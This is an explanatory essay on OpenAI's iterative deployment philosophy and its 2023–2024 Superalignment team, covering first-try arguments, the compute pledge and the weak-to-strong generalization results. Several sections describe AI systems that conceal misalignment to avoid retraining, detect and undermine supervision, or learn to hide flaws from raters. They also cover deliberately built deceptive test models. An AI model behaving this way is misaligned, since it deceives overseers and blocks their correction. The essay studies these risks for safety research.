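# What OpenAI's Superalignment team and safety departures of 2023–2024 showed about iterative deployment

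## What is iterative deployment, and what is a first-try problem?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. The company holds that the way to make such systems safe is iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, learning from what goes wrong, and using that knowledge to build the next, stronger model. Between July 2023 and May 2024, a Superalignment team at OpenAI worked on how to control AI far more capable than people, a problem the company said its existing methods would not solve. OpenAI dissolved the team after both of its leaders resigned, one of whom said that safety had given way to products.

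Iterative deployment relies on problems showing up in use while they are still small enough to fix. The Superalignment team existed because some problems might not show up that way.

In AI, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans across most intellectual work. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. A model trained only to do this makes a poor assistant, since it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark the better ones. A separate model learns to predict those marks, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted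 marks. The method depends on people's judgement, so if a wrong answer looks right to them, training rewards it.

All of this requires compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train, study and run their models. Compute is expensive and scarce, so safety experiments compete for it with serving customers and training the next product.

### How OpenAI came to release in steps

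On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and declined to publish it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It released a much smaller version for researchers. It called withholding the full model an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months.

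In May 2019 OpenAI turned the experiment into a procedure called staged release. It would publish a family of models from smallest to largest and use the time after each release to see what people did with them. It released a version with 345 million parameters to everyone and gave two larger ones only to partners working on security and on society's readiness for such models. When deciding what to release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others would build an equivalent, and what signs of misuse had appeared. It also published large samples of the models' output so that outsiders could work on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI released the full model later that year.

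In June 2020, OpenAI changed how it released its models. It gave outside developers access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets them send requests to a model that stays on OpenAI's own machines. This matters for safety because a company can monitor, restrict or switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI staff described a routine of risk analysis before launch, a small first group of users, pilots of new uses, and reviews afterwards. They said deployment had taught them far more than research alone could have. Miles Brundage, who led the company's policy research, and Jan Leike were among the co-authors. Leike went on to lead the Superalignment team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and later accused OpenAI of neglecting safety.

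That case concerned misuse by customers. In February 2023, five months before the team's founding, OpenAI extended it to AGI itself in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company wrote that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, so one should deploy weaker versions of the technology and adapt, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Gradual release was meant to provide information about the systems, through what the company called a tight feedback loop, and to give people, governments and institutions time to adjust. A release could serve the second purpose well and the first badly, since the public may get used to chatbots without anyone learning how a much stronger system would behave.

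The 2023 text also contains more reservations than its reputation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it would operate as if the risks were existential, that it would need new alignment techniques for stronger models, and that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. It thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly fast. Its aim was to "minimise" one-shot scenarios, which implies that it still expected some to remain and that somebody would have to work on them.

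Two months later, in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI used the phrase "iterative deployment" and defended the practice by arguing that researchers can learn only so much in a laboratory, because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. The company had held GPT-4 back for more than six months of safety work, and said later systems might need longer.

The best-known statement of the philosophy is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when systems would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that discontinuous world, developers could only practice for the moment by treating current systems with more caution than their apparent power warranted, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly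 useful systems. In this continuous world, it argued, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety. OpenAI also warned against assuming "alignment by default", called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive, and said it might in some cases restrict a model to trusted users or a closed setting.

OpenAI published this ten months after the Superalignment team was dissolved, so the text cannot show what the company's leaders believed when they founded the team or allocated compute. *Planning for AGI and beyond* is better evidence of that, and it already placed the first AGI on a continuum. The later text lacks the earlier one's warning about speed.

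Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected to this account of the history. He wrote that the GPT-2 release, in which the company put the model out in increments and shared lessons at each step, was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said none of the caution came from thinking of AGI as a sudden leap. The 2019 documents support him on the motive, since every danger they list involves people misusing text generation and none involves a leap to AGI. He is slightly generous about the method, because OpenAI did not name the staged procedure until three months after it first held the model back.

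Brundage's larger worry was about the burden of proof. If OpenAI counts its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake because no disaster followed, then anyone who wants to delay a release must bring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) made the related point that nobody knew in 2019 what the full model would do in the world. It turned out to do very little, but OpenAI released it in stages to find that out while the company could still stop. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved part of the way towards Brundage's view. He still called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credited it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment.

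In July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI applied the term "iterative deployment" to limited internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model before or without public release, and said that the experience had reinforced the value of the approach. On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, which is a different order from learning after release.

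### The argument that some problems allow only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Scientists usually solve hard problems by failing repeatedly, and he thinks people would work out alignment within a century or so if they had unlimited retries. But once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, a serious mistake in its alignment would leave nobody to try again.

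Yudkowsky grants that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. His argument is roughly that training works by running a system, looking at what it does and correcting it, which nobody can do in conditions where its mistakes are fatal. All the training therefore has to take place where the system is too weak, or too confined, to do fatal harm. Good behaviour must then carry over to dangerous conditions, which differ in kind because a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked.

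On this view, some faults cannot appear until a system has the options that make them possible. Yudkowsky's example is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look better aligned than it is. He guesses that this fault appears about midway through the sequence of superintelligence's alignment problems, so around half of them would first appear when systems can already disguise what they are doing. Nobody has measured this distribution, but whatever the true figure, observation is a worse guide to the problems that appear after deception does.

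Yudkowsky allows that researchers could try to produce such problems early, on purpose, in a laboratory. To succeed, he says, they would have to foresee all the problems that matter, produce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work when the real problems appear. He thinks this "sounds possibly kinda hard".

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, reached a similar place by a route that needs less science fiction. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) he started from how engineers work in most fields: try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it, repeat. If that loop works for alignment, humanity probably survives, and so people who want to reduce the risk should mostly prepare for the cases in which it breaks. (This is advice about where extra effort does most good. It does not by itself show that the loop is likely to break.)

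Iterative deployment can fail when problems are hidden. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers' problems go unseen. He thinks RLHF has the same structure. People rate outputs by how good they look, so training removes the faults they can see and favours those they systematically overlook. This can happen with quite weak systems, even if nobody intends to deceive. Wentworth concedes that organisations constantly hide problems this way and humanity has survived, but he argues that twentieth-century mistakes weren't powerful enough to cause human extinction.

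The loop also breaks when nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but the damage to people took decades of large-scale use to show, so no laboratory trial of ordinary length would have revealed it. The failure was gradual and observers survived it, but it went on for a long time before anyone could connect the harm to its cause.

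Together, the two essays describe a first-try problem as one that people must solve before it first occurs in earnest, because failure would be irreversible or would go unnoticed. Yudkowsky stresses irreversible failures, while Wentworth stresses unnoticed ones.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide the history of AI into Before and After the point where systems become able to kill everyone, or to resist correction, if they prefer to. Developers must align a system Before, and the alignment has to hold After. They illustrate the problem with Bob, a co-worker you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first try him out as mock dictator of your town, but there he would know that the townspeople are watching and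 can still throw him out. As the real dictator he would command an army, so his good conduct in the trial is weak evidence of how he would rule the country.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such a gap can sometimes be crossed. Engineers sometimes get a space probe right the first time, under conditions they could never fully reproduce on Earth, because they have well-tested theories of how the parts behave. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI research has nothing comparable. Researchers can simulate the tempting situation for an AI and see what it does, but if the AI falls for the simulation, that shows it is less capable than the system that matters.

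### The reply from gradual progress

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work on language models at OpenAI before he founded a research group of his own, answered Yudkowsky within weeks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he separated two claims that he thought Yudkowsky ran together. One is that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. Christiano accepts it. The other is that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try, and this he rejects. (Yudkowsky's own text, as we have seen, grants more here than the charge implies.)

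Christiano's main reply was that developers keep training as capability rises, so they can practice on each system before facing a slightly stronger one, and no method has to work across the whole jump from a weak system to an all-powerful one. He also doubted that systems would hide dangerous abilities for long, since training rewards impressive performance and weeds out models that hold back. He argued that researchers can study deception in advance, and that solving it would let them see the other problems again and work on them. If deception remains unsolved, he thought, those other problems hardly matter.

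Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, updated the reply in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He imagines generations of Bobs instead of one. An early Bob does the work of an intern, a later one manages a team, and another becomes mayor of a town and then governs a province. For the first-try story to hold, every Bob would have to appear perfectly helpful while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely. He expects increasingly large visible failures, and so more than one chance to get things right.

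Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below the essay that moving continuously between two points does not remove the need to generalise from one to the other. He argued that, however small the steps, at some stage a failure kills the people who would have observed it. Another participant made the objection more precise, using X for the level of capability above which a deceptive system can reliably avoid detection and Y for the level at which AI systems could take over. If Y is far above X, researchers can study deceptive systems only up to X and will not see a failure between X and Y, even if every step is small, but their methods have to work all the way to Y.

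So gradual progress helps only as long as failures keep appearing. If Y is close to X or below it, the many chances Barak describes are real. Nobody knows where the two levels are, and according to a Lawfare review of the book, one question Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled is what happens before the first superhuman system. The steps must also actually be small. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ considerably from earlier ones.

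Christiano, the leading critic of the first-try argument, also made concessions that support preparing early. He wrote that people will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force anyone to solve it until it is too late. He thought this made the scientific problem only a little harder but the institutional problem vastly harder. He added that no existing plan was likely to work without much revision, and that if the problem proved severe and arose quickly, it would be better to have a clearer plan well in advance.

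### When a failure can teach

A failure can make the next system safer only if someone notices it, people survive it with enough control left to change course, and it resembles what the next, stronger system will do. People survived the harm from leaded petrol for decades but learned nothing from it until somebody made the connection. A failure on Yudkowsky's critical try doesn't meet the second condition, because people would not survive it. Mock-dictator Bob's failures don't meet the third, because whatever he does wrong in the town, he does while the townspeople can remove him.

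The conditions can be partly met, and they determine only whether people can learn from a failure. People must still act on what they learn. Barak himself accepts that they might explain away a series of warnings, and so fail every time despite having many tries.

OpenAI's philosophy is plainly right for a problem like a chatbot that insults its users. Everyone survives the insults, users notice them at once, and some users publish them. The next model will learn from similar text by similar methods, so it will probably have the same tendency, and a fix for the current model is a fair start on fixing the next. The developer collects the offending conversations, has people rate polite answers above rude ones, trains the model on those ratings, and checks the new version against the old examples before release. A few rounds of this will reduce the rudeness more than a year of speculation would.

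Wentworth's worry partly applies even here. If the people rating the answers also prefer ones that agree with them, the developer replaces obvious insults with flattery, which users enjoy and seldom notice or report.

A system might behave well only while people can still correct it. It could do this without malice, if it had picked up an aim its developers didn't intend and could tell that revealing that aim would lead them to retrain it. It would do what they asked during testing and the first years of use, so its record would be identical to that of a well-aligned system.

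How much a clean record should reassure a developer depends on how often a model that hides its misalignment would slip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer starts by giving a one in ten chance that a new model is of this kind. If such a model never slips, a million faultless conversations leave the chance at one in ten, because both kinds of model were certain to produce them. If it slips once in a thousand trials, independently each time, then 5,000 trials without a slip bring the chance below one in a thousand. The dispute between Barak and Yudkowsky is in large part about that rate. Barak expects it to stay well above zero, since systems that are imperfect at every other task should be imperfect at concealment too. His opponents expect it to fall as capability rises, in which case the slips all come from the clumsier systems. A developer who trains those slips away will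 not be able to tell from the test results whether the model has become aligned or better at concealment.

All three conditions are then in doubt. People have nothing to notice while the system is under control. When its behaviour changes, it does so because people can no longer correct it, so they may not survive the failure or be able to reverse it. The failures they saw earlier came from systems that differed from this one in the respect that matters.

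The remaining option is to produce the failure deliberately. Researchers can train a small model to behave well under observation and badly otherwise, then give it to colleagues who don't know what is wrong with it and see whether their methods detect and remove the fault. Yudkowsky doubts that the results would carry over to a superintelligence, while Christiano thinks a good part of them would. Either way, the experiment takes skilled people and compute, and it has to start before any user has complained, even though chatbot customers in 2023 were not waiting for the result.

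## Why did OpenAI set up the Superalignment team?

Leike and Sutskever proposed to run such experiments, as part of a larger programme, in *Introducing Superalignment*, which OpenAI published on 5 July 2023. They thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade and could disempower humanity or even cause its extinction, and they admitted that OpenAI had no way to steer or control it. They focused on superintelligence instead of AGI because they did not know how fast the technology would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

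### Why current methods would not scale

OpenAI argued that RLHF depends on people's judgement, and that people won't be able to reliably judge the work of systems much smarter than they are. So RLHF, and any other method that relies on human supervision in the same way, will fail for such systems. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for writing that its techniques "will not" scale, rather than "may not".

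Leike gave an example in an August 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. Suppose a future model writes a long, complicated program with a hidden security flaw, and a rater who misses the flaw marks the program as good. After many such ratings, the model has had plenty of evidence about which bugs people catch and which they miss. The ratings are equally consistent with "don't write bugs" and "don't write bugs that humans find", so developers cannot tell from the ratings alone which lesson the model has learned.

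Nobody can learn from a failure like this, because nobody notices it. Releasing the model to more people does little to help, since most users are no better at finding the flaw than the raters were. They may be happy with the program until somebody exploits the flaw.

In a footnote, OpenAI named two more assumptions that might break down. One is that a model's good behaviour in training will carry over to new situations after release. The other is that a model cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. A model that could do so might behave well only under supervision, like the system described at the end of the previous section. Two of the three conditions would then break, because nobody would notice the model's failures, and earlier models, which lacked this ability, would have failed in different ways.

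Leike seems to have taken this possibility seriously. A listener to Wiblin's podcast asked whether more capable models would also be more aligned, given that GPT-4 was better aligned than GPT-3.5. Leike advised against betting on it. He said that the models of 2023 knew little about how developers were training them, and that researchers would face different problems once models did know.

The argument shows only that people cannot supervise a superintelligence unaided. They might still be able to do so with help, and the team's main hope was to provide that help.

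### Practical alignment moves to the product teams

Leike gave a more ordinary reason for a separate team in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. In 2022, OpenAI's alignment researchers worked in two groups. One did the practical work of aligning the company's most capable models, and the other worked on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT succeeded, improving RLHF became a product effort that, by Leike's estimate, involved more than a hundred people across many teams. The second group became the Superalignment team, which had about 20 members in July 2023.

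Iterative deployment worked as intended for problems that users could see. OpenAI released a product, people found faults in it, and the company assigned many staff to fix them. But users could not complain about a model that did not exist, so their complaints would not lead OpenAI to assign a hundred people to work on one.

Another of Wiblin's listeners asked why OpenAI didn't first make GPT-4 immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Leike thought that work should continue, but said that getting really good at it would not necessarily help much with the hard problems of aligning superintelligence. He wanted to solve those problems before it became necessary.

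### The plan

OpenAI wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast amount of compute, and use it to align stronger systems. Leike told Filan that he pictured AI taking over the work task by task, from writing code and running experiments to suggesting what to try next. He wanted to automate at least 99% of the tasks. If people did only one task in a hundred, the same staff could do roughly a hundred times as much research.

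Leike expected models to become clever enough to do alignment research, at OpenAI or elsewhere, without his team working toward it. His team's job was to make sure that people could trust that research once it was good enough to be useful. An AI that writes alignment papers could recommend a technique that looks sound but gives the AI, or its successors, more power. A human reviewer might miss this, just as scientific reviewers have sometimes missed fraud for decades.

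Training such a system requires someone to judge its work, which brings back the problem with RLHF. The team's answer was scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI work that they cannot judge reliably alone. In the simplest version, one model writes a program and another critiques it. A person who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once the critic points to the right line. Leike described to Wiblin an experiment, run before the team existed, in which people with AI critiques found 50% more flaws in summaries than people without them.

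Leike also had a way to test whether a model's critiques left out flaws the model could detect. Researchers take a good answer and insert a subtle flaw, so they know which version is worse. They train one copy of the model to tell flawed answers from sound ones, and have another copy write critiques. If the first copy detects many flaws that the second never mentions, the model can detect problems that it isn't reporting to the people who rely on it.

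Filan worried that the procedure could go wrong in the same way as RLHF. People might reward critiques that sound good, use those critiques to judge further critiques, and end up with a very persuasive system that was no better at finding real faults. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to find out and said the team could measure it. Alongside oversight, the team would study generalisation, particularly from questions people can check to questions they can't.

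The next part of the plan was validation, meaning tests of whether the training had worked. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and use interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, to look for signs of deception. Leike wanted to keep these tests separate from training because if developers adjust a model every time a lie detector goes off, they may end up with a model that still lies without setting off the detector.

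Finally, the team would train misaligned models on purpose and check that its methods caught them. Leike's example was a model that runs a certain piece of code whenever it thinks nobody is looking. The code does nothing, so the experiment is safe, but the model has to deceive people to run it. He compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by getting inside and shaking your hand. The researchers would study the model without trying to repair it. They wanted to see how much help it needed before it could lie consistently enough to pass their tests, since this would indicate how close ordinary models were to doing the same.

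OpenAI's stated goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Leike told Filan that the team should know which techniques it would use by mid-2025 and have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026, leaving the last year for aligning superintelligence. If AI progress was slower, the work would take longer but also be less urgent. The team would have to convince the machine learning and safety communities that it had succeeded, because Leike thought a company could too easily convince itself.

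### The pledge of computing power

The plan assumed that compute could be turned into alignment research, so it needed a lot of compute. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to work on aligning superintelligence. Many people understood the pledge to be larger. Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI was giving the project over 20% of its compute. Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, wrote in The Information that the company would dedicate 20% of its compute to the team.

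The pledge applied to compute "secured to date", so its size was fixed in July 2023. Leike told both interviewers that this included what OpenAI could already use and what it had on order. Later purchases did not count. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips (an invented number), the pledge would have been 20,000. If its stock then doubled every year, those 20,000 would be 1.25% of its 1.6 million chips after four years.

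OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the team. Leike told Wiblin that another team might use much of the allocation to scale up a method his researchers had developed. OpenAI gave no schedule, so "over the next four years" could mean a fifth of the machines from the first day or a total reached by 2027.

Even on the narrow reading, the promise was large. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* reported posts in which Leike called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research up to then. He told Filan that OpenAI wanted a share big enough to show it was serious, but that a much bigger one could have led people to ask whether the company could still train leading models. He expected to be able to get more if the team needed it.

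### Aligning the next model

When Wiblin raised the difficulty of aligning a system vastly smarter than people, Leike said that he didn't know how to do it, that he didn't think anyone did, and that perhaps nobody alive could. He said his team only had to align the next generation, which he called "GPT-N+1". He reasoned that if people could align a system about as capable as the best human alignment researchers, that system could work out how to align a slightly stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. At each step, people would need enough confidence in the new system to use it for alignment research.

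The team had an iterative plan of its own. The researchers had already tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough. They planned to try again with GPT-5, which did not yet exist, and if necessary with GPT-6. Leike called GPT-5 a good testing ground and said the researchers needed real-world feedback to know whether they were making progress.

This resembles iterative deployment, except that the team was supposed to do most of the learning in the laboratory, before anyone needed the results. Leike agreed with Wiblin that a misaligned model could cause trouble inside a company that had never released it, and said that safety reviews should start before training begins. He told Filan that he found a fast takeoff, in which AI improves extremely quickly, "reasonably likely". That would leave little time to learn from one release before the next system arrived.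 Human researchers could not keep up, but automated ones might if someone had already worked out how to trust them.

One of Wiblin's listeners asked Leike how he would verify a solution before the "first critical try". Leike said it was too simple to imagine researchers pressing a button, reading the AI's answer and hoping for the best. The AI's first task would be to help align the next model, and people would examine its results, publish them and ask outsiders for their views. This is a good answer to the fear of a single leap from today's systems to superintelligence, but a weaker one to the objection that small steps stop helping once failures are no longer visible. Leike knew this, and told Wiblin that he worried much more about measuring a system's alignment than about improving it.

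### What critics said at the launch

Critics often complained that the plan assumed a solution to the problem it was meant to solve. An AI that matches people at alignment research can probably do many other things too, including research on making AI more capable. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, said developers had to solve alignment before they built human-level intelligence, because by default they would not control it. As Mowshowitz reported, Leike replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that making a roughly human-level system aligned enough to help is much easier than solving the problem once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system did not exceed human level.

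Leike came closest to answering that in a comment on Mowshowitz's essay. He wrote that language models had been moving fairly slowly through the range of human ability, and that GPT-4 was perhaps at the level of a well-read undergraduate. He therefore expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research without being far more capable than the people checking them. Christiano also thought it very plausible that people could get a huge amount of research out of AI before takeover became a significant risk. He expected the risk to become large eventually, and thought developers would then need something new.

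Mowshowitz feared that if people aligned one AI, which aligned a second, which aligned a third, flaws would build up along the chain, as in a game of telephone. Leike answered that if an AI only proposes a technique, and people check it and apply it to the next model, then people are still doing the aligning. He compared the plan to building the first compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions. Programmers write a minimal compiler in machine code, then use it to build a better one.

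All this depends on people being able to check the technique. Leike thought they could, because judging work is generally easier than doing it. Most people can pick a good smartphone, for example, but very few could build one. Mowshowitz thought judging was easy mainly in the cases nobody worries about. In chess, he pointed out, working out who is winning takes nearly the same skill as playing well. Leike granted this but replied that anyone can see who has won. His concession weakens his argument more than he suggested, because researchers would have to judge an alignment technique before they used it on a much stronger system, which is like judging a chess game that is still being played.

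Yudkowsky asked how the team would know if it was failing or progressing too slowly. According to AIwire, Leike said that they would "stare at the empirical data as it's coming in", measure progress on each part of the research, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. Mowshowitz called it "fatal" to judge the project by how well current models behaved, since the reason for having the team was that success with GPT-5 might not carry over. Leike replied that it depended on what one inferred. A well-behaved GPT-5 would not prove that anyone could align superintelligence, but methods for aligning an automated researcher had to start working on some earlier model. That is true, but he had also told Wiblin that the right methods might not work well on GPT-5 yet, so either success or failure with GPT-5 could be misleading.

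According to Mowshowitz, Shapira first called the team "awesome" and said it was more than any competitor was doing. But Shapira agreed with the psychologist Geoffrey Miller that OpenAI should promise to abandon its work on more capable AI if it had not solved alignment within four years. Later that month, he argued in The Information that the company should pause instead of trying to harness superintelligence.

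Leike told Wiblin that OpenAI could pause, but its competitors might carry on. If the leading companies all agreed to stop, he said, new ones would appear, and better chips would keep making it cheaper for them to catch up. He would welcome extra time but wanted a plan that worked without it. This is a reasonable case against stopping alone in 2023, but it does not address Miller's demand for a commitment that would apply only if the research failed. Wiblin relayed a milder version, asking whether OpenAI could promise not to deploy systems above a certain capability without broad scientific agreement that they were aligned. Leike did not offer a promise, but said the company would eventually have to convince scientists because the world would not let it build something catastrophically dangerous. He said that if the research failed, the team should admit it and argue for slowing down, and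 that OpenAI's nonprofit board could refuse a release even when there was a commercial reason for it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted the research would be as far-sighted as OpenAI suggested. He expected the company's culture to push the team towards work immediately useful for products. Leike replied that some of the work, such as scalable oversight, would be immediately useful, but most of it probably wouldn't.

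Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected from the opposite direction. He wrote that nobody simply "solves" the safety of turbojets or cars, and that engineers make them reliable by refining them continuously. This is more or less the argument for iterative deployment, but LeCun was using it against a team that OpenAI had set up to work ahead of deployment. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agreed with LeCun that alignment was not a puzzle to be solved once and for all, but she supported planning ahead because progress might be very fast and "we might not have the luxury of taking it step by step" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

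### Insurance against the limits of deployment

Cotra's view is probably the best guide to how the team fitted into OpenAI. The team resembled insurance, because OpenAI agreed to commit compute and researchers' time in case learning from releases stopped being enough. Its work was consistent with the deployment philosophy, since the company went on releasing models and the team meant to test its methods on each new one. But the team did more than apply that philosophy, because it existed to work on failures that customers would not report, or would report too late. Leike expected fixing the failures they did report to be of limited help.

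But OpenAI did not promise to delay releases if the team's research fell behind. Leike described to Filan a scenario in which a new system is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried, and every week of delay costs the company something like a billion dollars. The company waits a week, then another, but the experts' tests are inconclusive and they ask for more time while the commercial pressure keeps growing. Leike said that he would really love to avoid this situation, and that the way to do it was to get very good at measuring alignment beforehand.

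## What did the team's research find?

The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), was an early attempt at that kind of measurement. It studied how much of a strong model's ability a much weaker supervisor can bring out. Leike and Sutskever were co-authors.

Nobody could study how people would supervise a superintelligence, because none existed. Earlier researchers had either worked on theory and toy problems or studied people supervising models less capable than themselves. The team instead had a small model supervise a large one, with the small model standing in for people and the large model for the superintelligence. The small model makes mistakes that the large one could avoid, as people would when marking a superintelligence's work. The experiment is also quick to run because it needs no new human raters, and researchers can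 score the results against known correct answers.

A student model trained on a bad teacher's answers might learn to give bad answers. But it might also do better than its teacher, because a large model has already learned a great deal from its first round of training on text. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher then only has to indicate which task the student should perform. When the student ends up better than its teacher in this way, it is called weak-to-strong generalization.

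### The procedure and the metric

The researchers split a dataset in half. They trained a small model on the correct answers to the first half, then had it answer the questions in the second half. Its answers, mistakes included, became the "weak labels" on which they trained a large model. To see how well the large model could do without the small model's mistakes, they trained another copy on the correct answers and called its performance the "strong ceiling". All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much compute in its initial training as the smallest.

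To compare results across tasks, the team defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, its student 70%, and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 10 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 50%. The PGR would be 0% if the student did no better than its teacher and 100% if it matched the ceiling model.

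PGR measures how much of the available improvement the student made, so it can be high for a poor model. The student in this example still gets three questions in ten wrong. In a side experiment with photographs, the team used an old image classifier, which was right 56.6% of the time, to teach two newer ones. One student reached 60.7% and the other 64.2%, but the less accurate student had the higher PGR (57.8% versus 41.5%) because its ceiling was much lower.

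### Results by task

The first set of tasks came from 22 standard language datasets, covering topics including ethics, common sense and sentiment. The team turned each into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. Students almost always beat their teachers. PGR was above 20% even when the teacher was tiny, and often above 50% for the largest students. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap.

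In the second family, models had to find the best move in chess puzzles. PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest teachers. For any given teacher, it fell with larger students. Some students with very weak teachers outperformed those teachers but did worse than the same model with no chess training beyond the games in its original data.

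The third task came from ChatGPT. The team trained small reward models, which predict people's ratings in RLHF, on OpenAI's own preference data and used them to teach larger ones. The larger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller.

Leike concluded from this that RLHF will not scale. If a strong reward model learns little beyond what its weak supervisors can judge, an assistant trained to satisfy it will learn to satisfy those supervisors, even when they are mistaken. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" was more cautious, stating in its abstract that RLHF-like techniques "may" scale poorly without further work and in its list of findings that they "will likely" do so.

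The cautious wording fits the evidence better. The experiment showed that the simplest form of training transfers poorly on one dataset, and the researchers said they could not explain why results were so much worse for reward models than for language tasks. The correct answers in this dataset were human raters' preferences, so a model could at best learn to predict those preferences well. The test could therefore show a student model recovering human judgement from a flawed copy of it, but not surpassing human judgement, which superalignment would require.

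### Letting the student disagree

The team's most successful improvement was an auxiliary confidence loss. In training, a loss is a number that measures how far a model's answer is from a target, and the training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. Normally the target would be the teacher's label. The confidence loss mixes in the student's own opinion:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

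The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct, while a large student's prediction leans towards "incorrect" and is rounded to zero. At first the target is 0.70, so training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.18, and training moves the student's prediction further from the teacher's.

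On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR for the largest student and smallest teacher from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, reported that GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level teacher performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It described the method as a proof of concept and reported that it did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

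The method works only if the student's initial answers are usually better than the teacher's. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could confirm that this was true of most of the language tasks. People supervising a superintelligence would not have them, and the method would reinforce confident errors as readily as confident correct answers. It also relied on the researchers having balanced the datasets so that half the answers were "yes", because they set the cut-off for rounding accordingly. Somebody looking for rare acts of sabotage among millions of harmless ones would not know the right proportion.

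The team also tested a version of Leike's plan to align each model with help from the one before. In chess, the researchers placed two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest, each taught by the one below, rather than having the smallest teach the largest directly. This bootstrapping clearly improved the results, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all with reward models. Small steps help when the size of the step causes the trouble, but with reward models even small steps went badly.

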